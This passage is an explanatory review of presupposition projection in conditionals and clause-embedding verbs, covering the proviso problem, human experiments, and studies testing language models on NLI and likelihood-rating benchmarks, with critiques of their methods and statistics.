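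For "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", c + A is {1, 2}. Theo has no wife in world 2, so the update fails until the listener accommodates something. Removing world 2 is enough and leaves {1, 3, 4}. That set still includes world 4, in which Theo is a bachelor who likes sonnets, but an ordinary listener would conclude that Theo has a wife.

### The proviso problem

The linguist Bart Geurts named this mismatch the proviso problem in 1996. Mandelkern and Rothschild (2018), in *Independence Day?*, show that it concerns accommodation in particular. Suppose Mark has said that either Theo doesn't hate sonnets or he has a wife, and everyone has accepted this. If Susie now says "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", it would be odd to reply "Hey wait a minute! I didn't know Theo had a wife!" The reply is natural if Susie makes her remark without this background. The rule seems to predict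 correctly which contexts admit the sentence, but not what listeners add to a context that doesn't admit it.

Sometimes they add only the conditional. "If Buganda is a monarchy, then Buganda's king will be at the meeting" suggests that if Buganda is a monarchy, it has a king rather than a queen, but not that Buganda has a king. A solution has to explain both kinds of case.

Defenders of the rule usually appeal to common sense. It would be strange for a speaker to assume that if Theo hates sonnets, he is married, yet have no view on whether he is married, so the listener supposes that the speaker takes him to be married. Mandelkern (2016), in *Dissatisfaction theory*, objects that listeners strengthen the presupposition even when common sense gives them reason not to. For example, it sounds odd for a speaker to admit not knowing whether John plays any sport and then add "if he has a stress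 fracture, he'll stop running cross-country now". The weak presupposition, that if John has a stress fracture, he used to run, is sensible to believe and would make the speech coherent, but listeners still take the speaker to assume that John runs.

Mandelkern proposes that a presupposition projects whole unless the context and the "if" clause together already entail it. Rob van der Sandt's binding theory, which treats presuppositions much like pronouns that need something to refer to, also makes "Theo has a wife" the normal presupposition. So there is no single "theoretical" answer to what the sonnets sentence presupposes, though one test of language models assumes there is.

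### Comparing two probabilities

Lassiter (2012), in *Presuppositions, provisos, and probability*, replaces the set of worlds with a probability distribution over them. Instead of being certain in every A-world, p must then be likely enough given A:

Pr(p | A, c) ≥ t

where t is a high threshold. Whether the listener also ends up believing p depends on how this probability compares with Pr(p | c), the probability of p before anyone supposes A. Hating sonnets has no bearing on being married, so for Theo the two are equal. If they stay equal, raising one above t raises the other above t, and the listener concludes that Theo has a wife. Being a monarchy makes having a king much more likely, so the listener can accept that Buganda has a king if it is a monarchy without believing that it has a king. If A makes p less likely, the account again predicts the unconditional inference, because Pr(p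 | c) is then even higher than Pr(p | A, c).

The weak point is the phrase "if they stay equal". Suppose the listener starts with a 50% chance that Theo hates sonnets and an independent 40% chance that he has a wife, and that the threshold t is 95%. The smallest repair is to raise the chance of a wife to 95% in the case where Theo hates sonnets and leave it at 40% in the other case. The overall chance of a wife is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 67.5%, well short of the threshold. Mandelkern and Rothschild argue that ordinary learning works this way. Someone who hears that Bill will probably go to the party if Ted goes does not conclude that Bill will probably go. In their view, saying that listeners preserve independence when they accommodate, but not when they learn, restates the proviso problem.

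They allow that independence may still help to decide which inference listeners choose, even if it can't explain how the stronger one arises. Silk (2022), in *Challenges for independence-driven and context-repair responses to the proviso problem*, describes further difficult cases in which speakers seem committed to p, although the context already satisfies the conditional and nobody has assumed that A and p are independent.

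### What people infer

Experiments on people support a role for independence but show much more variation than the standard examples suggest. *An Experimental Investigation of Presupposition Projection in Conditional Sentences* (Romoli, Sudo and Snedeker, 2011) used invented monsters. Participants read either "If Googlemorph is flying, then his wings are big and strong" or a version in which he is drinking orange juice. Another sentence denied the "if" clause, for example "But Googlemorph is not flying", and participants picked the matching picture. Participants who concluded that Googlemorph has wings must choose a monster with wings, but those who drew only the conditional inference can also choose a wingless one.

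Participants chose the wingless monster 35.6% of the time when the "if" clause was about flying and 19.5% of the time when it was about orange juice. Participants who drew only the conditional inference could have picked either monster. Assuming that these participants chose at random, Romoli and colleagues estimate that 26.3% of answers reflected the unconditional inference in the flying version and 58.2% in the orange juice version.

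In a second experiment they covered the picture of the winged monster and told participants to choose it only if no visible picture fitted. Most now chose the wingless monster, even in the orange juice version. The instruction favours the weaker reading, but the choices show that this reading is available when A and p are unrelated.

*Selecting Presuppositions in Conditional Clauses. Results from a Psycholinguistic Experiment* (Domaneschi, Carrea and colleagues, 2016) found a similar split among Italian students, who listened to clues about fictional crimes and then picked the sentence that fitted best. For the clue "If Luke is a writer, then his book is sold at the bookshop", the options were the conditional "If Luke is a writer, then he has written a book", the unconditional "Luke has written a book" and two wrong answers. After clues like this, in which the "if" clause made the presupposition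 likely, students who only had to listen chose the conditional 48 times out of 60 and the unconditional 10 times. After clues with an unrelated "if" clause, such as "If Luke is tall", their choices were almost even, at 24 to 22, and the rest were wrong answers. When the students also had to remember coloured shapes, the 48 to 10 majority shrank to 33 to 25, which suggests that the conditional inference takes more effort. Some students may also have chosen the conditional because it sounds more like the clue.

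These results matter for the datasets below, which treat the unconditional inference as what "humans" conclude.

### CONFER: does the model notice the "if" clause?

*Let's CONFER* presents a dataset that varies how the if-clause (A) relates to the presupposition (p). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated 3,600 conditionals from templates written by two linguists, with either "again" or a possessive such as "his daughter" as the presupposition trigger. Adding negated, questioned and "Sam believes that" versions, along with contradictory hypotheses, brought the total to 18,000 pairs. The expected label for p is "neutral" when A and p are logically connected and "entailment" when they are unrelated.

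This table gives each model's recall on the possessive items, which is roughly the percentage of expected labels it found. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B answered a prompt without examples. RoBERTa was trained for the NLI task on MultiNLI but not on CONFER.

| Relation of A to p | Example | GPT-4o | Llama | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equivalent | If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter to the party. | 66 | 75 | 49 |
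| A entails p | If the king has a son over 30, the king's son is bald. | 72 | 86 | 43 |
| p entails A | If John has children, he'll bring his four-year-old daughter. | 72 | 75 | 47 |
| A makes p likely | If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit. | 52 | 41 | 71 |
| unrelated | If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up. | 54 | 12 | 85 |

RoBERTa and Llama failed in opposite ways. RoBERTa correctly inferred that John has a sister, but also tended to answer "entailment" where the "if" clause should have filtered out the presupposition. Only half of its "entailment" labels across the dataset were correct. Llama did well on filtering but almost never inferred that John has a sister. Each model seems to have been biased towards one answer, which is correct at only one end of the table. GPT-4o was the only one of the four prompted models to score even moderately at both ends,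 and its overall accuracy was 64%.

The prompt may partly explain Llama's failure, since it told the models to answer "entailment" only if the hypothesis "must always be true". By the context rule, the Toronto sentence guarantees only that John has a sister if he flies to Toronto, so "neutral" is a reasonable answer under that instruction. Adding one example for each of the five relations raised GPT-4o's score only slightly, to 66%, and lowered Llama's from 52% to 39%. Training RoBERTa and its relative DeBERTa on IMPPRES or NOPE first didn't help either, and often made their accuracy on CONFER worse.

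One linguist labelled the whole dataset, and a computer science student relabelled a fifth of it. They agreed on 99.86% of the labels. Given the experiments on monsters and crimes, such close agreement suggests that both were applying the same rule, and it is weak evidence of how ordinary readers would split over the labels.

### Theory labels and human labels

Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, turned the proviso problem itself into an NLI test. They started with 900 CONFER pairs in which the hypothesis p had the label "entailment", and expanded them to about 8,500 pairs in four subsets:

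| Subset | What changes | Example premise | Hypothesis | "Human" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit. | John has a wetsuit. | entailment |
| 2 | sentence structure | Sarah believes her friend is upstairs. | Sarah has a friend. | entailment |
| 3 | trigger phrase | If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch Titanic again. | Nadia has watched Star Wars. | neutral |
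| 4 | link between the two clauses | If Sarah attends a movie festival, she'll never watch Star Wars again. | Sarah has watched Star Wars before. | entailment |

Every pair also has a "theory" label, which is always "neutral" because the context rule predicts only the conditional. On Subset 1, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, trained on MultiNLI but not yet on CONFER, matched the human labels 100% of the time and the theory labels 0% of the time. Azin and colleagues conclude that the models agree with people rather than with the theory. But all the human labels in this subset are "entailment", so a model that matches all of them can't match any of the theory labels, and a model that always answered "entailment" would get the same scores.

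The human labels are also questionable. They come from CONFER's annotators, and only one computational linguist checked the new versions. For the scuba diver sentence, *Let's CONFER* describes the conditional presupposition as the natural one, yet the label here for "John has a wetsuit" is entailment.

Subset 3 is much more informative because it includes items that IMPPRES lacked, in which the trigger is present but introduces a different presupposition. For example, "Nadia will never watch Titanic again" presupposes that she has seen Titanic, but nothing follows about Star Wars. Before training on CONFER, the models correctly answered "neutral" for only 24% to 52% of the changed items. After training, they scored below 4% on those with "again". Results on the possessive items varied widely. Where A and p were unrelated, DeBERTa got every changed item wrong, while Llama got more than 80%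 right.

Some of the changed items are debatable. "She'll never watch a George Lucas movie again" makes it quite likely that Nadia has seen Star Wars, and a reader applying the loose standard of ordinary NLI data might accept that she has. The same reasoning doesn't work for Titanic. The collapse is good evidence that these models often answered "entailment" when they noticed a trigger, without checking what it applied to.

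#### Tracing the answer back to words

To find out which words influenced the models, Azin and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients. It compares the real input x with a blank baseline x′ and gives each input feature i a score:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

F is the model's output, such as its score for "entailment". As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to the real sentence. The derivative measures how sensitive the output is to feature i at each point, and the integral averages this sensitivity over the path. Multiplying the average by the total change in the feature gives the feature's contribution. For a toy model with F = x₁ × x₂, a baseline of zero and inputs of 2 and 3, each input contributes 3, which adds up to the output of 6.

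Azin and colleagues then divided the average score of the trigger words by the average for all words. On Subset 2, this ratio was between 11 and 17 for RoBERTa and below 1 for DeBERTa, although both models got at least 99% of the labels right after training on CONFER. So models with similar accuracy can use the words quite differently. DeBERTa may have had little need for the trigger words because "entailment" was nearly always the correct label.

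On Subset 3, the ratio did not differ significantly between the original and changed sentences. Azin and colleagues take this to confirm that the models rely on the trigger's position and not its meaning. It doesn't confirm this, because a model that correctly detected "Titanic" in place of "Star Wars" would also have to rely on the trigger phrase. Integrated gradients can show that a phrase matters to the answer, but not what the model infers from it, so the evidence for trigger-spotting is the models' wrong labels.

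Subset 4, which varied only the link between the two clauses, revealed a side effect of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models still got nearly all the possessive items right, but on the changed "again" items Llama scored 47% and the other models less than 15%. Before fine-tuning on CONFER, all the models except Gemma had scored above 80% on these items. Many CONFER sentences that combine "again" with a related "if" clause are labelled "neutral", and the models had apparently learned to use that combination as a shortcut. Their attention, which is how heavily a model weights other words when processing a given word, also shifted most on these items.

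The two generative models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, have only about a billion parameters each, and they were again prompted to say what "must" be true. We can't tell from the results how a large modern model would do on Subset 3, which would be the most useful part to rerun.

### Ratings from people, GPT-5 and three other models

Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, collected new human data and tested larger models. They wrote 90 conditionals about 30 things a person might have, each with three "if" clauses:

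- **relevant:** "If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit."
- **somewhat relevant:** "If Tim likes swimming, he will pack his wetsuit."
- **irrelevant:** "If Sara likes coffee, she will forget her wetsuit."

A preliminary study with 30 people confirmed that the "if" clauses differed as intended in how likely they made p. In the main study, 120 other people rated how likely p was on a scale from 0 to 7. Half of them also saw a line of background such as "Sara is from Ottawa". GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B rated the same items and explained their reasoning.

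Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, then judged each explanation against a checklist of 52 yes/no questions, or 59 when there was background. The questions included whether the model being tested correctly identified the trigger and whether its rating fit its reasoning. The score is the percentage of "yes" answers. Two doctoral students in linguistics checked 5% of the explanations and agreed with each other 89% of the time and with Claude 79% of the time.

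| Model | Mean rating, relevant | Mean rating, irrelevant | Rank correlation with people, without / with background | Mean error | Checklist score, without / with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.83 | 6.53 | not significant in either | 1.34 | 70.7 / 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.60 | 6.93 | not significant / 0.26 | 1.90 | 72.6 / 60.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.60 | 5.17 | 0.21 / 0.30 | 1.14 | 47.9 / 40.5 |
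| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.37 | 6.03 | 0.25 / 0.38 | 1.32 | 50.9 / 39.1 |

The mean ratings are those without background. The mean error is the average distance from the human rating in points on the scale.

Azin and colleagues find it paradoxical that the small models explain their ratings badly yet rate more like people than the large models, which explain theirs well. They suggest that the small models imitate human ratings through surface associations. They acknowledge that the checklist may reward fluent explanation more than good reasoning, and that it is based on one theory of presupposition.

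The models match people only weakly. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a model ordered the items as people did, and Qwen's best result is 0.38. GPT-5's error is almost the same as Qwen's. Even Llama's error of 1.14 is unimpressive, because human averages varied little. In the statistical model fitted to the ratings without background, the averages for the nine kinds of item run from about 3.9 to 5.4, so always answering 5 might have done as well.

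#### Did background help?

The study's text and its published table give opposite accounts of how background affected the checklist scores. According to the text, background generally improved the scores, with notable gains for Llama and Qwen in accuracy and in handling presuppositions, but coherence suffered. In the table, all four totals are 7 to 12 points lower with background. Llama's accuracy score fell by 14 points and Qwen's presupposition score by 15, and coherence is the only category in which all four models improved.

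The table is probably right, because its figures are consistent with each other. For each model, the average of the category scores it implies for the condition without background is within about one point of the total it implies. Reversing the category arrows breaks this match.

Part of the fall in the totals comes from a difference in scoring. The version with background has an extra category, use of context, in which the models scored only 12% to 30%. On the average of the four shared categories, GPT-5 scored the same with and without background, and the other three models scored about 3 to 7 points lower with it. So there is no sign that background helps overall.

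We also cannot attribute the difference to the background line alone, because only the prompt with background describes a game in which someone draws a card with a name on it and says something they know about that person.

#### What a likelihood rating measures

GPT-5 gave the same rating, 6, for Jack's wetsuit, where the "if" clause is about whether he scuba dives, and for Sara's, where it is about whether she likes coffee. Azin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relied on the word "his" or "her" and ignored relevance. But on the probabilistic account that motivates their study, an irrelevant "if" clause should lead a listener to accept outright that the person has a wetsuit. Liking coffee has nothing to do with wetsuits, so a speaker who mentions "her wetsuit" presumably takes it for granted that Sara has one, whereas Jack may have one only if he dives.

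On average, GPT-5 and Gemini rated p higher after irrelevant "if" clauses, as predicted, both with and without background. The differences are modest, and each model answered each item only once. A model that accepted p whenever the sentence contained a possessive would also give high ratings throughout, and Gemini's ratings are close to the maximum everywhere. The ratings therefore don't prove that the models weigh relevance as the theory says, but they are poor evidence that the models fail to understand presupposition.

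People showed the opposite pattern. When no background was given, their fitted average for unlikely possessions such as wetsuits fell from about 5.0 after a relevant "if" clause to 3.9 after an irrelevant one. This seems to contradict the monster experiment, in which unrelated "if" clauses made the unconditional inference more common.

The contradiction may come from the question. How likely Sara is to have a wetsuit depends both on whether the reader accommodates the presupposition and on how common wetsuits are. If a is the chance that a reader accepts p because of the sentence, and otherwise falls back on general knowledge, then very roughly

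judged probability of p = a + (1 − a) × Pr(p | c)

If 95% of people own a smartphone and 5% own a wetsuit, a reader for whom a is 0.5 in every sentence will judge the person in the sentence 97.5% likely to own a smartphone and 52.5% likely to own a wetsuit, although the presupposition projects equally strongly in both cases. A relevant "if" clause can also raise the rating without any projection. Wondering whether Jack is a scuba diver suggests that he might be, which makes him more likely to own a wetsuit. Some participants may also not have taken seriously the sentence saying that Sara will forget her wetsuit if she likes coffee, because it is hard to see why anybody would say that.

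A model can therefore match the human ratings better because it knows who tends to own what, or worse because it projects presuppositions more consistently than people do. The preliminary study collected ratings of how likely each possession was without any "if" clause. Comparing the main ratings with those would remove some of the effect of general knowledge.

The monster experiment offers a better question. After "If Sara likes coffee, she will forget her wetsuit", the test could add "Sara doesn't like coffee" and ask whether it follows that she has a wetsuit. A reader who took her wetsuit for granted will say yes, while one who inferred only that she has a wetsuit if she likes coffee will say that there is no way to tell. To check for filtering, the test could ask the same question after "If Sara has a lot of luggage and a wetsuit, she will forget her wetsuit" and a denial of the "if"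 clause. In the scuba diver version, general knowledge would still have some effect on the answer, because learning that Jack doesn't dive makes it less likely that he has a wetsuit.

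## "Know", "think" and other verbs: projection as a matter of degree

Someone who asks "Does Judith know that Marie is in Brussels?" normally takes for granted that Marie is there, but someone who asks "Does Judith believe that Marie is in Brussels?" does not. De Marneffe (2021) uses this pair to illustrate the traditional split among verbs that take a "that" clause, called clause-embedding verbs. Factive verbs such as "know", "discover" and "regret" are said to presuppose that the clause is true, while non-factive verbs such as "believe" and "think" are not. On this view, the presupposition is a fixed part of the verb's meaning, so a verb either has it or lacks it. De Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser call this the conventionalist approach in *Factivity in doubt*.

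But the presuppositions of factive verbs sometimes fail to project. In an example from the linguist David Beaver, a writer who has not tried a method on wombats would like to hear "if anyone discovers that the method is also wombat-proof", and clearly does not assume that it is. One such sentence proves little, because speakers can override a presupposition whenever its trigger is embedded. Linguists have therefore collected ratings from many people to find out how often this happens and with which verbs.

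### Three sets of human ratings

*The CommitmentBank* (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) contains 1,200 passages from news articles, fiction and conversations. The last sentence of each has a clause-embedding verb under negation, in a question, with a modal or in an "if" clause. People rated how certain the speaker was that the embedded clause was true, from −3 (certain it is false) to 3 (certain it is true). Whether a verb is traditionally classed as factive predicted the ratings very weakly, and clauses under some non-factive verbs projected more than clauses under "know".

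In real passages, however, more than the verb can affect the ratings. In one, Claudia "could see" that it was cruel to lock a man up for a crime he did not understand, and every rater gave it a 3. They may have done so partly because they agree with Claudia.

MegaVeridicality (White and Rawlins, 2018) tests 517 verbs in sentences with almost no other content. People read sentences like "Someone didn't think that a particular thing happened" and answered the question "Did that thing happen?" with "yes", "maybe or maybe not" or "no". On the traditional view, "know" should get a "yes" for both the plain and the negated sentence. "Prove" should get a "yes" only for the plain sentence, because proving something entails that it is true but does not presuppose it. White and Rawlins tested whether such properties predict which kinds of clause a verb accepts, and found that they do not do so reliably.

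In *Prior beliefs modulate projection*, Degen and Tonhauser (2021) varied the verb and the plausibility of the content separately. Participants read a fact, such as "Julian is Cuban" or "Julian is German", and then a question from a speaker, such as "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?" They rated how certain the speaker was that Julian dances salsa. The more likely they found the content beforehand, the more certain they took the speaker to be. This held for individual participants as well as on average.

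Intermediate averages do not by themselves rule out a sharp line between two classes of verb. An average of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 could mean that every reader is fairly sure, or that seven in ten are certain and the others override the presupposition. The overlap in the CommitmentBank is harder to reconcile with a sharp line, although the passages with non-factive verbs may have happened to discuss accepted facts. Either way, a verb's class is not enough to predict what readers will infer, so it is a poor source of correct labels for a test.

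### Six open models compared with people

*Measuring Bias and Agreement in Large Language Model Presupposition Judgments* (Atwell, Simons and Alikhani, 2025) tested six open models on much the same tasks that human raters had done for NOPE, the CommitmentBank and MegaVeridicality. The models were Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, Mistral, Mixtral and Phi 4. Some prompts included three worked examples, and some included the text before the target sentence.

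The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings for the two sets about clause-embedding verbs, and macro F1 for NOPE. The F1 score for a label is high if the model finds most of the items with that label and seldom applies it to other items. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Dataset | Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
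| NOPE | macro F1 | Llama 3.2, 0.30 (no examples, no context) | Mixtral, 0.52 (examples and context) |
| CommitmentBank | rank correlation | Llama 3.2, 0.34 (examples, no context) | Llama 3.3, 0.79 (examples and context) |
| MegaVeridicality | rank correlation | Mistral, 0.05 (no examples) | Llama 3.1, 0.82 (examples) |

Examples helped most on MegaVeridicality, where Mixtral's correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.57. Atwell and colleagues suspect that models tend to avoid answering "yes" or "no" about sentences with so little content until they have seen examples. Three examples can hardly teach a model the meanings of 517 verbs, so the low score without examples is probably a poor measure of Mixtral's grasp of the verbs. But Phi 4 barely improved, from 0.08 to 0.10, and examples lowered Llama 3.1's score on NOPE from 0.49 to 0.43.

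Context raised the correlation on the CommitmentBank for every model except Mixtral. On NOPE, it helped four of the six models when the prompt had no examples, but only two when the prompt included examples.

Parrish and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models did worst on clause-embedding and implicative verbs and well on clefts. Here, four of the six models did best on clause-embedding verbs, and scores for clefts were low. The change of measure may explain much of this difference. If 95% of the items for a trigger are labelled "true", a model that always answers "true" is right 95% of the time, but its macro F1 is only about 0.32 because it scores zero for the two labels it never uses. The scores for clefts were between 0.32 and 0.40, so these models may have been right about most clefts.

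For all six models, ratings correlated less with human ratings on factive verbs than on non-factive ones. With examples and context, Mixtral's correlation was 0.44 for factives and 0.65 for non-factives, while Llama 3.1's was 0.69 and 0.73. This gap could arise even if the models understand both classes equally well. If people rate most factive sentences near the top of the scale, the differences between those sentences are small and partly random, which limits how high any model's correlation can be. Comparing the average distance between human and model ratings for each class would help to show whether the models do understand factive verbs less well.

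Llama 3.1 tended to differ most from the average human rating where people disagreed with each other. For a sentence about a woman who "wished she could say she was sorry now", nine people gave ratings of 1, 2, −3, −1, 1, 2, 0, 3 and 3. Llama's rating of 3 counts as a large error against their average of 0.89, though two of the nine also gave a 3.

#### Gender and political ideology

Atwell and colleagues also sorted the CommitmentBank sentences by the gender of the verb's subject. With examples and context, every model's answers matched people's judgments more closely on sentences with male subjects than on those with female subjects. The gap ranged from 0.05 for Mistral to 0.27 for Mixtral. They describe the pattern as consistent across prompts, but their full results contain two reversals and a tie among 24 comparisons. The male and female subjects also appear in different sentences, and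 those with female subjects may be harder.

Another possible cause is gender bias among the human raters. To rule this out, Atwell and colleagues ran a second test, although on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2022, and not on the six open models. They took MegaVeridicality sentences that begin with "Someone", changed only that word in the prompt, and compared GPT-3's answers with people's ratings of the original sentences:

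| Subject | Accuracy (%) | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| someone | 36.5 | 0.43 |
| a man | 30.4 | 0.14 |
| a woman | 28.1 | 0.10 |

Most of the drop comes from replacing "someone" with "a man", which is hard to explain as bias against women. The remaining difference between "a man" and "a woman" is 0.04, and Atwell and colleagues report no significance test for it. GPT-3 also did little better than guessing among the three answers on the original sentences. The test shows that changing a detail that should not matter can disrupt a weak model's answers. It is poor evidence of a gender bias, and it does not show whether newer models have one.

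The findings about political ideology are weaker still. They cover only the Wall Street Journal passages, which a classifier with an average F1 score of 0.55 sorted into left, right and neutral. For passages labelled economically right-wing, Mixtral's correlation with people was −1.00 under one prompt and 1.00 under another. Neither figure was statistically significant, and a swing this large would be expected with only a handful of passages.

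### Adding background facts

Pan and Bergen (2025), in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, gave the salsa experiment to three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). They combined 20 contents with 20 verbs, and paired each content with one fact that made it likely and one that made it unlikely. In a typical item, the model reads that Julian is German and that Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?" It then rates from 0 to 1 whether Paul is certain that Julian dances salsa.

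In a separate task, the models rated how likely each content was given the fact alone. They clearly had the relevant knowledge. Their average ratings were between 0.13 and 0.16 after the unfavourable facts and around 0.7 after the favourable ones. The facts also affected how certain they took the speaker to be:

| Model | Average certainty, unlikely content | Average certainty, likely content |
|---|---|---|
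| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.26 |

These averages cover all 20 verbs. GPT-4's ratings varied from verb to verb much as people's did, but the facts had only a small effect on them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o made the opposite mistake. When the fact about Julian made the content unlikely, they gave low ratings for almost every verb, so the differences between verbs largely disappeared. The exceptions included "know" and "be annoyed".

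### A speaker and a listener in four equations

Pan and Bergen compared the three models with a mathematical model from Pan's master's thesis (2023), built in the Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework. In RSA, a listener works out what a speaker believes by asking why the speaker chose those words over others. Let p be the content that Julian dances salsa, and let b be the speaker's degree of belief in p, from 0 to 1. The speaker can ask one of five questions: whether p is true, whether John knows p, whether he knows not-p, whether he thinks p, or whether he thinks not-p.

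The calculation begins with a literal listener, L₀, who takes each question u to require a minimum degree of belief θ:

L₀(b | u) ∝ 1 if b > θᵤ, and 0 otherwise

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we divide the results by their total to make them sum to 1. The next equation gives the usefulness of a question to the speaker:

U(u; b) = ln L₀(b | u) − C(u)

A question is useful if it would lead the literal listener to the speaker's actual degree of belief. C(u) is a cost, which is higher for questions that contain a negation or an embedded clause. The speaker, S₁, then prefers useful questions:

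S₁(u | b) ∝ exp(α × U(u; b))

The larger α is, the more reliably the speaker picks the most useful question. Finally, a pragmatic listener, L₁, estimates what the speaker believes:

L₁(b | u) ∝ S₁(u | b) × P(q_MC | u) + P(b) × P(q_CC | u)

Here q_MC means the speaker is asking about the main clause (what John knows), and q_CC means the speaker is asking about the embedded clause (whether Julian dances salsa). Their probabilities sum to 1 and depend on the verb. If Paul wants to find out whether Julian dances salsa, his wording reveals little about what he believes, so the listener relies on the prior P(b), which reflects background facts.

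#### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the two questions with "not". b can only be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and α is 1. The threshold is 0 for "Does Julian dance salsa?", 0.3 for "think" and 0.7 for "know". An embedded clause lowers U by 0.405, which multiplies exp(U) by 2/3.

The literal listener gives each of the three beliefs a probability of 1/3 after the plain question. After "think" the listener gives 1/2 to each of the beliefs 0.5 and 0.9, and after "know" gives the whole probability to 0.9. For a speaker whose belief is 0.9, exp(U) is therefore 1/3 for the plain question, 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for "think", and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 for "know". Dividing by the total of 4/3 gives the bottom row of this table:

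| Speaker's belief b | plain question | "think" | "know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Now Paul asks "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?" The listener has learned that Julian is German, so the prior probabilities of the three beliefs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose that a question with "know" is about the main clause 80% of the time. The last equation gives:

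- b = 0.1: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- b = 0.5: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- b = 0.9: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

Dividing by the total of 0.60 gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, so the listener's best estimate of Paul's belief is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.70. If Julian is Cuban, we reverse the prior probabilities. For "think", suppose that the question is about the main clause only 20% of the time. The estimates are then:

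| Fact | Before Paul speaks | After "think" | After "know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian is German | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Julian is Cuban | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

"Know" raises the estimate in both cases, and the fact about Julian matters more after "think". Both effects appear without any rule that makes "know" factive and "think" non-factive. The addition in the last equation is essential. Standard RSA models instead follow Bayes' rule and multiply the speaker term by the prior, which in this example would give 0.9 after "know" whatever Julian's nationality.

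### Does a better fit show that beliefs are needed?

The comparison with human ratings covers only "know" and "think", because the RSA model has no other verbs. For each model, Pan and Bergen fitted a regression that predicts the human ratings from the model's ratings. They scored it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for a better fit:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(likelihood of the human ratings)

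where k is the number of parameters in the regression. The table also gives the difference between each model's average rating and the human average, which was about 0.70 for "know" and 0.31 for "think".

| Model | AIC | Difference from people, "know" | Difference from people, "think" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 221.6 | +0.14 | +0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 309.3 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 342.0 | −0.12 | −0.22 |
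| GPT-3.5 | 380.4 | −0.28 | −0.16 |

The RSA model fit best by a wide margin. Adding its predictions to the regression for any of the GPT models improved the fit significantly, but adding a GPT model's ratings to the regression for RSA did not. Pan and Bergen conclude that explicit representations of belief, such as the variable b, might be necessary for human-like projection inferences.

RSA's average for "think" is nevertheless about as far from the human average as GPT-4's, in the other direction. The AIC hardly reflects this error, because a regression can shift and stretch a model's ratings before comparing them with people's. A model that is too high by a similar amount everywhere is therefore barely penalized. RSA was better at predicting which items people would rate higher, but not at predicting the ratings themselves.

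RSA also had the advantage that people's answers had already shaped its predictions. Pan and Bergen took the values of α and the two costs from an earlier fit to people's projection ratings for the same two verbs. That fit also used Degen and Tonhauser's ratings of how likely each content was, and the final comparison uses certainty ratings from the same study. The GPT models were given no human ratings and used their own estimates of what is likely. The AIC does not correct for this difference, since k counts only the regression's parameters. The uncounted parameters are a smaller problem than the use of human data, since counting all three would add only 6 points to RSA's AIC, far less than its 88-point lead over GPT-4.

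A fairer opponent would be a formula with the same human data and no beliefs in it, such as

rating = a + b₁ × (1 if the verb is "know") + b₂ × (prior likelihood of the content)

If this formula predicted new ratings as well as RSA does, the variable for the speaker's belief would not improve the predictions. Pan and Bergen do not report testing this.

The ranking of the GPT models also gives little evidence about what is inside them. Pan and Bergen assume that these models have no explicit representation of beliefs, but they tested only the numbers the models gave when prompted. Those numbers changed a great deal with the wording. When the question was whether Paul "believes" the content instead of whether he is "certain" of it, GPT-4's average for "think" rose from 0.25 below the human certainty ratings to 0.16 above them. RSA still fit best with this wording.

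#### Evidence from 41 models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) looked at whether patterns in text can substitute for representing beliefs. In their stories, one character puts an object in a box and another moves it to a basket, either in front of the first character or without their knowledge. They measured whether 41 open models assigned a higher probability to "box" or "basket" as the ending of sentences like "John thinks the book is in the ...".

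Only 14 of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to whether John had seen the move. The best one was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people, and no model's probabilities fully explained the effect of John's knowledge on people's answers. But larger models did better, and the sample left out the leading closed models, so the gap may be due to model size rather than a limit on what models can learn from text.

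The verb itself also affected choices, and both people and models were more likely to choose the box, where the object no longer was, after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". Here the size of the human effect fell in the middle of the models' range. Even models that keep poor track of who saw what therefore seem able to learn, from text alone, some of what "think" suggests about the truth of its clause.

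### Do models keep belief apart from fact?

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) examines the difference between belief, knowledge and fact with a benchmark called KaBLE. One task gives the model a prompt such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether X is true or false, because people can believe false things.

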